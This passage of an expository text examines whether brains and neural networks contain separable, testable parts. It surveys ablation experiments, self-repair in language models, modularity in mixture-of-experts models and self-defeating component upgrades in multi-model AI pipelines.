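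Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys. This area, near the front of the brain, exchanges signals with IT, the visual area whose activity best reveals which object a monkey is looking at. The researchers recorded from IT while the monkeys identified objects. After about 150 milliseconds, IT's activity carried less information about the object than usual. The monkeys did worse on "late-solved" images, the ones for which IT normally needs extra time, and their choices became more like those of purely feedforward models.

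The monkey experiment is better evidence about brains than the similar experiment on Darwin VIII, because Darwin VIII's designers built it to rely on reentrant links. The drug blocked all of the prefrontal tissue's functions, not just its signals back to the visual system, so it could have affected the monkeys' decisions directly. But the change in IT shows that at least some of the effect reached the visual system, perhaps indirectly.

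This suggests that isolating a visual module affects test results more for some inputs than for others. Testing IT without the returning signal might give nearly the right answer for a car in plain view and the wrong one for a harder picture. If testers knew in advance which images are solved late, they could test the module alone on the rest. A test set of mostly easy pictures would hide the module's dependence on the returning signal.

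### Signals that appear almost everywhere

Researchers can also record from as many areas as possible, instead of silencing them, and look for the signals that a task requires. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) did this with the International Brain Laboratory in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, using 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to move it to the centre to earn water. In long runs of trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mice could also guess. They chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those with a blank screen.

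The probes covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons. Activity related to movement and to the reward appeared nearly everywhere. Activity related to the pattern was more local. It appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then rose gradually in some midbrain and hindbrain areas where activity also reflected the mouse's choice.

Widespread movement signals don't prove that every area helps to move the wheel. An area might receive a copy of the movement command so it can account for the movement, or it might respond to what the mouse feels and sees as the wheel turns. Jonas and Kording found a similarly misleading correlation in their chip, where some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the examples they showed was directly related to that brightness.

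Meshulam and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers silenced areas that seemed to be involved in a decision, without much effect on behaviour. The area may have carried the signal without contributing to the decision, or it may normally contribute but other areas can take over. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by silencing one area.

### Compensation in language models

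The same ambiguity exists in language models, where researchers can record everything and repeat an experiment exactly. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a player is known for. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the one it produced for a different prompt, and measured the change in the *logit*, or raw score, of the model's preferred next token.

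In one study, disabling an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late layers that normally lowered the score (logit) of the model's preferred token also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. So if a layer had been adding 1 point to the logit, removing it might lower the logit by only 0.3, and the layer would look much less important than it was.

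*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of interacting parts in GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). The model has to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three heads help it choose "Mary". The model's preference for the right name starts at 2.57 and falls by only 0.28 when all three are removed, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

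A backup that does nothing in the intact model is easy to mistake for a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues therefore removed each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and looked for heads whose removal mattered more the second time. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they replaced the three main heads with three others whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular.

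It is tempting to picture the backups as spare generators that start when the power fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think they are more like a brake that presses harder the faster a car goes. If the engine weakens, the brake eases off, and the car slows down less than expected. They had models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most for the answer. For a later component, the contribution to the right answer was roughly

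E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 substitutes the signal for the opposite answer. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is gone and 2 when it is reversed. Across four models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses that the researchers hadn't used to fit them.

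The two pictures may be compatible. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal disappears, so it would look like a dormant backup even though it follows the same rule throughout. A fixed rule would help separate testing, because engineers could learn it by varying the component's input, much as one could measure the gain of a unit in a loop by holding its neighbour at several values. Ordinary ablation gives only one point on the line relating the component's input to its contribution. But that line holds only over the signal's normal range, and each component's effect still has to travel through the rest of the model.

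Opposition between parts seems to be common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes supplied some of it instead. This can't fully explain compensation, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern.

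Compensation also seems to weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of name-completion task and divided up the effect of an ablation exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation.

When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 points of the deficit. The deficit is what the removed heads had been contributing directly. Of the recovery, 0.32 points came from release, which is weaker opposition from heads that normally oppose the answer; 0.51 from backup, the net change in everything else; and about 0.14 from normalisation, the final step that rescales the model's internal signals. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had also identified normalisation as a source of self-repair.

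They then compared models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same data in the same order. From a deficit of 0.5, the model with 410 million parameters recovered 0.55, ending slightly better than before the damage. The model with 12 billion parameters recovered only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of about 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model had much more opposition that the damage could release. These figures cover one ability in one family, though a second family showed a similar trend. They suggest that results from small models, which take less compute to study, can make parts of larger models look more dispensable than they are.

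### Designing an ablation test

An ablation first has to remove the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that existing code meant to switch off one attention head in GPT-2 small acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs together. The measured effects had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

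The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing signal. Many experimenters set it to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for a network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the chosen neurons the values they had for other capital questions, the answer hardly changed, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but they held no detectable information about any particular city, even though the zeroing result made them seem to store knowledge of capitals.

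Random neurons were therefore too weak a control for that claim. Huang used stricter controls. He used half of the examples to choose the five most important heads for a copying task, then tested those heads on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. This is strong evidence that the heads matter for copying, but not that they are specialised for it. When Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic, the difference was no larger than chance could easily produce.

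Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure in both tasks. The model got 0% of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so it could lose a lot of confidence before it made any more mistakes. Log-probability could still fall in both tasks. A test of a brain area or a software module can have the same problem if the task is too hard or too easy.

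When parts can compensate for each other, researchers need to remove them in combination. Suppose either of two parts is enough for a perfect score of 100. Removing one doesn't lower the score, so single ablations give each part a contribution of 0. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* discusses an alternative that treats the parts as players in a game and averages what each adds across different combinations. This method gives each part 50. In the ten-component example of cognitive synergy, it would give each component 10 points instead of 50 if the components were interchangeable. But ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and the heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10^43, so researchers usually have to test only a sample.

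Yavuz could test every combination of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. In a second study, he changed 12 neurons to make models give the answer to an intermediate step, such as "Simba" when the riddle's answer was "Scar". Changing the whole group made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect alone, so no single neuron was necessary.

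Finally, the result is specific to the system tested. Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model at lower precision, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the output lost only 0.54. A developer who measured only the output would underestimate the damage to the heads, and might then lower the precision of a larger model that compensates much less.

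## Whether trained neural networks contain separable functional parts

If a trained network has parts with separate functions, training must have produced them, because nobody designs its internal structure. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such parts by freezing a network's weights and searching for a small subset that was enough for one task. They trained one recurrent network to add two separate pairs of numbers. The subset they found for the first pair could add it with 100% accuracy on its own. Removing that subset reduced accuracy to 2% on the first pair and left it at 100% on the second. The network had therefore learned addition twice, in two separable parts, apparently because the two pairs arrived through different inputs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks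 out of two halves and found that the halves developed different functions only when very few connections ran between them.

In 2026, researchers carried out similar searches in much larger networks, and came to conflicting conclusions.

### Neurons for language and reasoning

Human brain scans show different networks of areas responding to language, to formal problems such as arithmetic and code, to physical events, and to other people's thoughts and feelings. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models divide up the same four domains, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

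Every problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers. For example, "86 + 15" became "86 + 16", and "the keys on the table", which needs the verb "are", became "the key on the table", which needs "is". The researchers then gave each neuron a score for the task:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much a small increase in the neuron's activity would raise the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.1 to the preference for "are". Its score is the difference in activity times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron that responds to plurals without affecting the verb scores zero.

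For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of 1,311 neurons, those averages correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Two lists drawn at random from the whole model would share about one, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. Part of the reason is that all four domains rely mainly on the same middle and late layers.

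A clustering program that grouped the tasks by their overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Because tasks in the same domain also use similar words, the researchers tried grouping them by the wording of the prompts, but the best score was 0.39. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but failed at the reasoning ones. They found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. The pattern in the larger models therefore seems to depend on their ability to solve the problems.

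Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by altering the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. In one of the models, they also set the neurons to zero.

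| Domain of the neurons | Swapped: same domain | Swapped: other domains | Set to zero: same domain | Set to zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The swapped columns are averages over six models, and all figures are drops in percentage points. For social reasoning, the difference between the swapped columns was not statistically significant.

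Both methods have selective effects, but setting the neurons to zero has much smaller effects because it only removes information, while a swap also supplies information that favours the wrong answer. With its top neurons for formal reasoning set to zero, the model still solved most formal problems, perhaps because other neurons compensated.

The method also misses neurons that are equally active on both versions of a problem. Such a neuron scores zero, and swapping its value changes nothing, even if the model can't solve either version without it. The neurons that Yavuz found for questions about capital cities were like this, because the model needed them but their activity hardly varied from one capital to another. Physical and social reasoning could share many such neurons without Han and colleagues detecting it. Their experiment shows that the signals that determine which of two answers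 the model gives pass through largely different neurons in different domains. This is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that the model has four separate reasoning systems.

Salatiello linked modularity to saving energy, and a brain saves energy if only a few of its neurons are active at once. But training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so the separation Han and colleagues found must have another cause. They suggest that it prevents interference, since if two kinds of problem depend on different neurons, a model that improves at one is less likely to get worse at the other. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

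### Groups of experts

A mixture-of-experts model seems a more promising place to look for modules, because its designers have already divided each layer into small networks called experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. A router picks eight experts for each token, and a ninth is always active.

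Before blocking any experts, Salomone and colleagues wrote down a hypothesis for each of six subjects: Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They hypothesised that the 16 experts the router favoured most for a subject formed a module for it. They then blocked each family of 16 experts in every layer, which forced the router to send tokens to other experts.

A family had to pass two tests to count as a module. Blocking it had to harm its own subject more than blocking 16 random experts usually would, and had to harm every other subject at most a third as much as its own. Under a stricter rule, the family also had to pass when the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each measurement.

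They measured harm, in nats, by how much less probability the model assigned to real text. The harm for Arabic was 1.80 nats, which means that the average token became about six times less probable.

| Family | Harm to own subject | Threshold from random experts | Worst harm to another subject | Simple rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
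| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Only Arabic passed the conservative rule. Spanish passed the simple rule by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009, so the number of modules under that rule could easily have been different. The Spanish family had looked clearly selective on the collection of texts the researchers used before they switched to Wikipedia articles.

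The result for mathematics depended on the measure. Blocking the mathematics family made general text only slightly less probable, but it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on general reasoning questions. Salomone and colleagues think that both kinds of question require the same reasoning, and that estimating the probability of a given text uses it less. That may be right, but they used only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions, so the drops amount to about four problems and nine questions. Blocking the code experts, by contrast, made the text of programming problems much less probable but had no effect on accuracy in a sample of 60.

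The researchers had used a compressed version of the model, so they repeated the test at full precision, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the conservative rule. They also checked their router analysis on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found the same separate groups of experts for languages and tasks that earlier researchers had reported. But they blocked families in only one model, and they can't explain why Arabic passed when the other two languages didn't.

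They also found that how often the router uses an expert is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Blocking up to 32 of the experts that the model used most widely across subjects lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

### Why the two studies disagree

Han and colleagues interfered with one neuron in a thousand, while Salomone and colleagues blocked one expert in eight. An expert contains many neurons, so a family of experts that includes the neurons for mathematics will probably include neurons for other things too.

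Han and colleagues' results show that selectivity depends heavily on the size of the part. In one model, swapping the top 0.1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 18.3 points in the same domain and 2.0 in the others, while swapping the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The larger sets would on average fail Salomone and colleagues' test of selectivity, because 16.6 is more than a third of 43.0. That test is also stricter than this comparison, because it uses the largest effect on any other subject rather than the average effect that Han and colleagues report.

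Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Salomone and colleagues chose experts by how often the router used them.

The tasks also differ in how much they involve. In a pair such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", almost everything the model needs is the same for both, so comparing them isolates a single decision, whereas a whole passage or a full solution draws on vocabulary, grammar and reasoning together. Arabic may be an exception because its script and vocabulary are distinctive enough for the router to separate it easily from other text.

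Both studies could therefore be right. A small set of neurons can have a large effect on one kind of decision and little effect on others, even though the larger parts of the network that produce these decisions overlap. We can't tell how much each difference in the studies' designs contributes to their different results, because nobody has changed them one at a time in the same model.

### What a single neuron does

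Han and colleagues' result would have surprised many researchers a few years earlier. Anthropic (2023) had argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one vision model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

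Some researchers have since returned to analyzing neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers describe its activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. This let them trace the steps of a computation from neuron to neuron.

If neurons turn out to be useful units after all, it will be easier to say what each one does, but the network may still not be modular. Each transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied has a clear job, yet most of the transistors needed for any of the three games were needed for all of them. Similarly, a neuron that detects plurals could help a model both choose a verb form and solve an arithmetic word problem.

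### Separate directions instead of separate neurons

A network can keep two functions separate even if every neuron takes part in both. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish three levels of modularity.

Two functions are separable at the *unit level* if they depend on different neurons. This is the ordinary idea of a module, and the one Han and colleagues tested.

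At the *orthogonal* level, the functions separate after a rotation. Suppose two neurons carry two signals, a and b:

neuron 1 = 0.71a + 0.71b, neuron 2 = −0.71a + 0.71b.

Both neurons carry both signals, so silencing either neuron damages both signals. But we can recover a as 0.71 × (neuron 1 − neuron 2) and b as 0.71 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2). If we plot one neuron's activity against the other's, the two signals lie along perpendicular lines, and rotating the plot by 45 degrees puts each signal on its own axis.

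At the *linear* level, a rotation is not enough. Suppose instead that

neuron 1 = a + 0.8b, neuron 2 = 0.6b.

The two signals now lie along lines only 37 degrees apart. A rotation keeps that angle the same, so it can't put each signal on its own axis. We can still separate the signals by stretching and skewing the graph, which means calculating a = neuron 1 − 1.33 × neuron 2 and b = 1.67 × neuron 2. Each level includes the one before it, since functions that separate by neuron also separate under these more flexible transformations.

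Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation in recurrent networks of 256 units. At every time step, they transformed the network's activity, set the coordinates assigned to one task to zero, transformed the activity back and let the network continue. They summarised the results in an index of double dissociation,

index = max{min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0},

where s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targeted, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task.

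In one experiment, a network received noisy information about both motion and colour, plus a cue that told it which to report. Intact networks got about 87% right on both tasks. Removing the motion directions lowered accuracy to 51% for motion and 84% for colour, while removing the colour directions lowered it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion. The smaller intended drop is 0.31 and the larger side effect is 0.04, so the index is about 0.28. Perfect separation would have scored only about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. The networks showed this separation only at the linear level, and the index was close to zero at the other two levels.

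The main experiment used networks that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks to compute each unit's output from its input with the softplus function, which is never negative, and others with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

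| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

After a rotation, the two tasks were clearly separate in the tanh networks. Anyone who examined only single units would conclude that the networks were not modular, and even a more thorough search for the best way to divide up the units reached only 0.08.

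The researchers used a flexible transformation and fitted it using the correct answers for each task, so it might have created a division that wasn't there. They checked this in ten of the motion-and-colour networks. The fitted maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The division was therefore a real property of the networks. The method can't produce a list of a network's modules, because someone has to name the two functions before using it to look for them.

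A more important limitation is that the two tasks in the table share no computation. Saha and colleagues also tried pairs that share some, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.05 in the softplus networks and practically zero in the tanh ones. These low values are reassuring about the method, because two tasks that need the same comparison shouldn't separate. But they also suggest that a general AI system would be hard to divide by task, since tasks such as planning a journey and explaining it to someone probably share a lot of computation.

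Saha and colleagues also applied the method to larger vision and language models, to look for separate directions for the content and style of an image, and for the meaning and grammar of a sentence. They judged these results by retrieval instead of ablation. For example, they took a picture in a certain painting style and checked how many of its nearest neighbours shared that style. In one vision model, neighbours found using the style directions were 16 times as likely to share the style as neighbours found using the content directions. When the researchers restricted the method to sorting neurons into two groups, the ratio was 1.1.

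Retrieval shows where information is, which is not necessarily where the model gets the information it uses. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Networks with two-way connections

Most of this evidence doesn't bear directly on Edelman's argument. Han and colleagues and Salomone and colleagues studied language models that are ordinary transformers, which lack the two-way wiring that Edelman thought would tie the parts together. The models may contain separable parts for that reason.

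Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks don't have this problem, because every unit can influence every other and activity cycles through the network many times in a trial. The researchers could still remove one task and largely spare another, which is evidence against Schierwagen's strongest claim, that strong nonlinear interactions rule out any division into components. The division was incomplete, though, because each task had some directions mostly to itself but also depended on activity that the two tasks shared. When the researchers removed everything outside the motion and colour directions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 72% on both tasks.

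Béna and Goodman's networks more closely resemble two brain areas linked by reentrant fibres. Each half had 100 units, all connected to one another, and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit, whether each digit was odd or even.

Béna and Goodman varied the number of links between the halves and measured in three ways how far each half specialised in its own digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links were present (fewer than 100 out of 10,000 in each direction). On the third it rose earlier, but it stayed low until the share fell to about 11%. A network could therefore look highly modular on a wiring diagram while its halves did much the same work. Edelman and Gally called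 the connections between cortical areas very sparse, but it is hard to say whether they are sparse enough to produce specialisation, because the brain is much larger than these networks and does many more things.

These results are compatible with those of Saha and colleagues because the two studies concern different kinds of division. Béna and Goodman tested whether functions follow a physical boundary that the designers drew, while Saha and colleagues searched for directions of activity that could involve all the units. An engineer can give one half of a network to another team with a list of the connections that cross the boundary. Handing over a direction would be much harder, because each of the 256 units may contribute to several directions at once. A surgeon has the same difficulty, because a lesion removes tissue rather than a direction of activity.

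### From removing a part to running it alone

Selective removal shows that other functions don't need the removed part, but not that the part can work without the rest of the system. Removing the ranker from the image captioner would leave the object detector working as before, but the ranker can't choose a caption without the detector and the language model. None of the 2026 experiments described so far tried to run a part by itself. A thousand or so neurons that matter for physical reasoning couldn't function without the layers that turn the question into their inputs.

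Wang, Bhagia and Min (*EMO*, 2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model so that small groups of its experts could be used alone. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't allow this because their experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation, so almost any text needs most of them.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which is always on. Wang and colleagues assumed that a document usually stays on one subject, and changed the training accordingly:

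1. For every token in a document, the router assigns a probability to each of the 127 experts it can choose from.
2. The program averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool.
3. Each token uses its eight most probable experts from that pool.

The documents had no subject labels. Wang and colleagues varied the pool size at random from 8 to 127 experts so that the model would learn to work with pools of different sizes. Training of this kind normally includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly. When the penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts. Wang and colleagues instead calculated it over many documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts while each document stayed within its pool.

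They then chose the most relevant experts for a subject and deleted the others. On questions from subjects such as physics and history, keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the score of an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data by about 10 and 15 points. A single example could be enough to choose a good group of experts. EMO's experts also specialised in subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews.

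The full EMO model did slightly worse than the ordinary model overall, scoring between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests and 0.4 points higher on the other. Both models are weak by current standards, scoring 12.0% and 13.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well in a much more capable model.

Each group of experts runs alone only in a limited sense. Wang and colleagues deleted experts but kept the attention layers, the router and the expert that is always on. The result is a smaller complete model that covers one subject, such as mathematics, rather than a module that could be added to a different system.

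EMO allows a more direct check than the ablation studies do on whether parts can be tested separately. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further by itself, and put it back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the group had done alone, perhaps because the router could again send tokens to experts that hadn't had the extra training. A team that tested only the separate group would have correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size.

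## Whether a better component makes a better system

EMO is unusual in having parts that engineers can take out, train and put back. The cyber security professor Eerke Boiten argues in *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024) that current AI systems have no such parts. In his view, the internal structure of a large neural network has no meaningful relation to what the network does, so engineers have no components on which to run unit tests or integration tests. They can only test the whole system, which has far too many possible inputs to cover. Because the entire network takes part in every computation, they also can't work out how much of it their tests have exercised. He concludes that professionals shouldn't use such systems for anything serious.

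Some of Boiten's argument is too strong. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, and Han and colleagues found neurons that matter much more for one kind of problem than for others. But nobody can state what those neurons ought to do, so Boiten is right that they would be hard to unit test. His argument is about single networks, though, and many AI systems consist of several networks that engineers can run and score separately. Boiten accepts a network as a component of a larger system if people can reliably detect and manage its errors. Engineers can unit test the components of these systems, but the tests are useful only if a component that scores better usually makes the system better.

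### Improvements that backfire

Suppose that model v passes its output to model w, and that L is a model's error on a fixed test. Engineers replace v with a new version, v′, and retrain w on the new outputs to get w′. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call the change a *self-defeating improvement* if

L(v′) < L(v) but L(w′) > L(w).

The downstream model does worse here even though it has had a chance to adapt to its new inputs. A drop would be unsurprising if the inputs had changed suddenly.

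Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts, and an increase in any of them can make an improvement self-defeating. The *upstream error* is the part that would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of its inputs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A second model that uses these representations to name breeds will get worse, and retraining it can't recover the lost differences.

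The *approximation error* comes from limits on the rules that the downstream model can learn. Suppose a medicine spoils below 2°C or above 8°C. A sensor estimates the temperature of each vial, and a model that can apply only one cut-off decides which vials to discard. Three vials are at 0°C, 5°C and 12°C. If a faulty sensor reads the first vial as 11°C and the other two correctly, a cut-off at 8°C discards both spoiled vials. With a perfect sensor, no single cut-off can sort more than two of the three vials correctly.

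The *estimation error* comes from having too little training data. A model that can use two cut-offs can represent the right rule, but it can't learn the lower cut-off unless its training data include vials that were too cold. The faulty sensor made cold vials look like hot ones, so the model didn't need such examples.

For a downstream model that uses two upstream models, Wu and colleagues count part of the upstream error as a *compatibility error*, which measures how badly the two upstream models suit each other. Suppose five of ten photos contain a cat. Detector A finds two of the cats, detector B finds the other three, and neither raises a false alarm. A is right about seven photos and B about eight, but a system that reports a cat whenever either detector does is right about all ten. If the engineers replace A with a copy of B, that component's score rises from seven to eight, but the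 system's score falls from ten to eight. Retraining the downstream model doesn't help, because the second detector no longer adds any information.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Its first model compares pictures from two cameras to estimate each point's disparity, or how far the point shifts between the pictures. Near objects shift more, so the system can calculate distance by dividing a constant by the disparity. Other models use these distances to locate cars and pedestrians.

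The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and a new version to minimise errors in disparity. The new version had a lower disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, with each version and with the true disparities. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

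| Detector | Original version | New version | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse with the better disparity model, and the fourth hardly changed. When the researchers scored positions as seen from above, all four got worse.

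The result for cars arises because a small error in disparity causes a larger error in distance when an object is far away. If the constant is 400, an error of one unit can move an object from 10 metres to 10.3, or from 50 metres to 57. Training the original version on distance therefore made it more accurate for distant points. The new version was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, and most cars were far away.

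The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new version was better, so the detectors should have improved. Wu and colleagues think that noisy data about distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new version raised the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

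The choice of component test was part of the problem. If the team had scored the disparity model on distance, the new version would probably have looked worse, and they wouldn't have installed it. But one model can serve many others, and a single score may not suit them all. True disparities raised every detector's score by 19 to 28 points, so better disparities do eventually help, even though this particular improvement didn't.

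Like the captioner, this system has no feedback loops, but its parts still became entangled. Removing feedback would not help the detectors, because they already send nothing back to the disparity model.

### People standing in for better components

A single upgrade doesn't show how often better components help. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied this more systematically in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using the image captioner that Kästner and colleagues later discussed. Building better components would have been slow, so they paid online workers to simulate them. Workers corrected the detector's lists of objects and activities, removed the language model's clumsy or nonsensical captions, and picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed these corrections into the running system and had workers rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

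| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting a whole component always raised the overall score. The gains from correcting each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. On average, the components therefore acted much more independently than the failures in individual pictures suggest.

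Correcting the activities was the exception, and it made the captions slightly worse. Given an accurate list of activities, the language model sometimes combined them into nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". Some corrections also raised the average rating but slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had already been satisfactory.

The designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but correcting the ranker helped more. They had good reason to be unsure, because some components compensated for earlier mistakes and a bad caption, such as the blender on the cake, could involve errors in all three components. Nushi and colleagues avoided the question of blame by asking what would happen if a given component were better. Engineers can answer this by experiment even when no specification identifies the component at fault.

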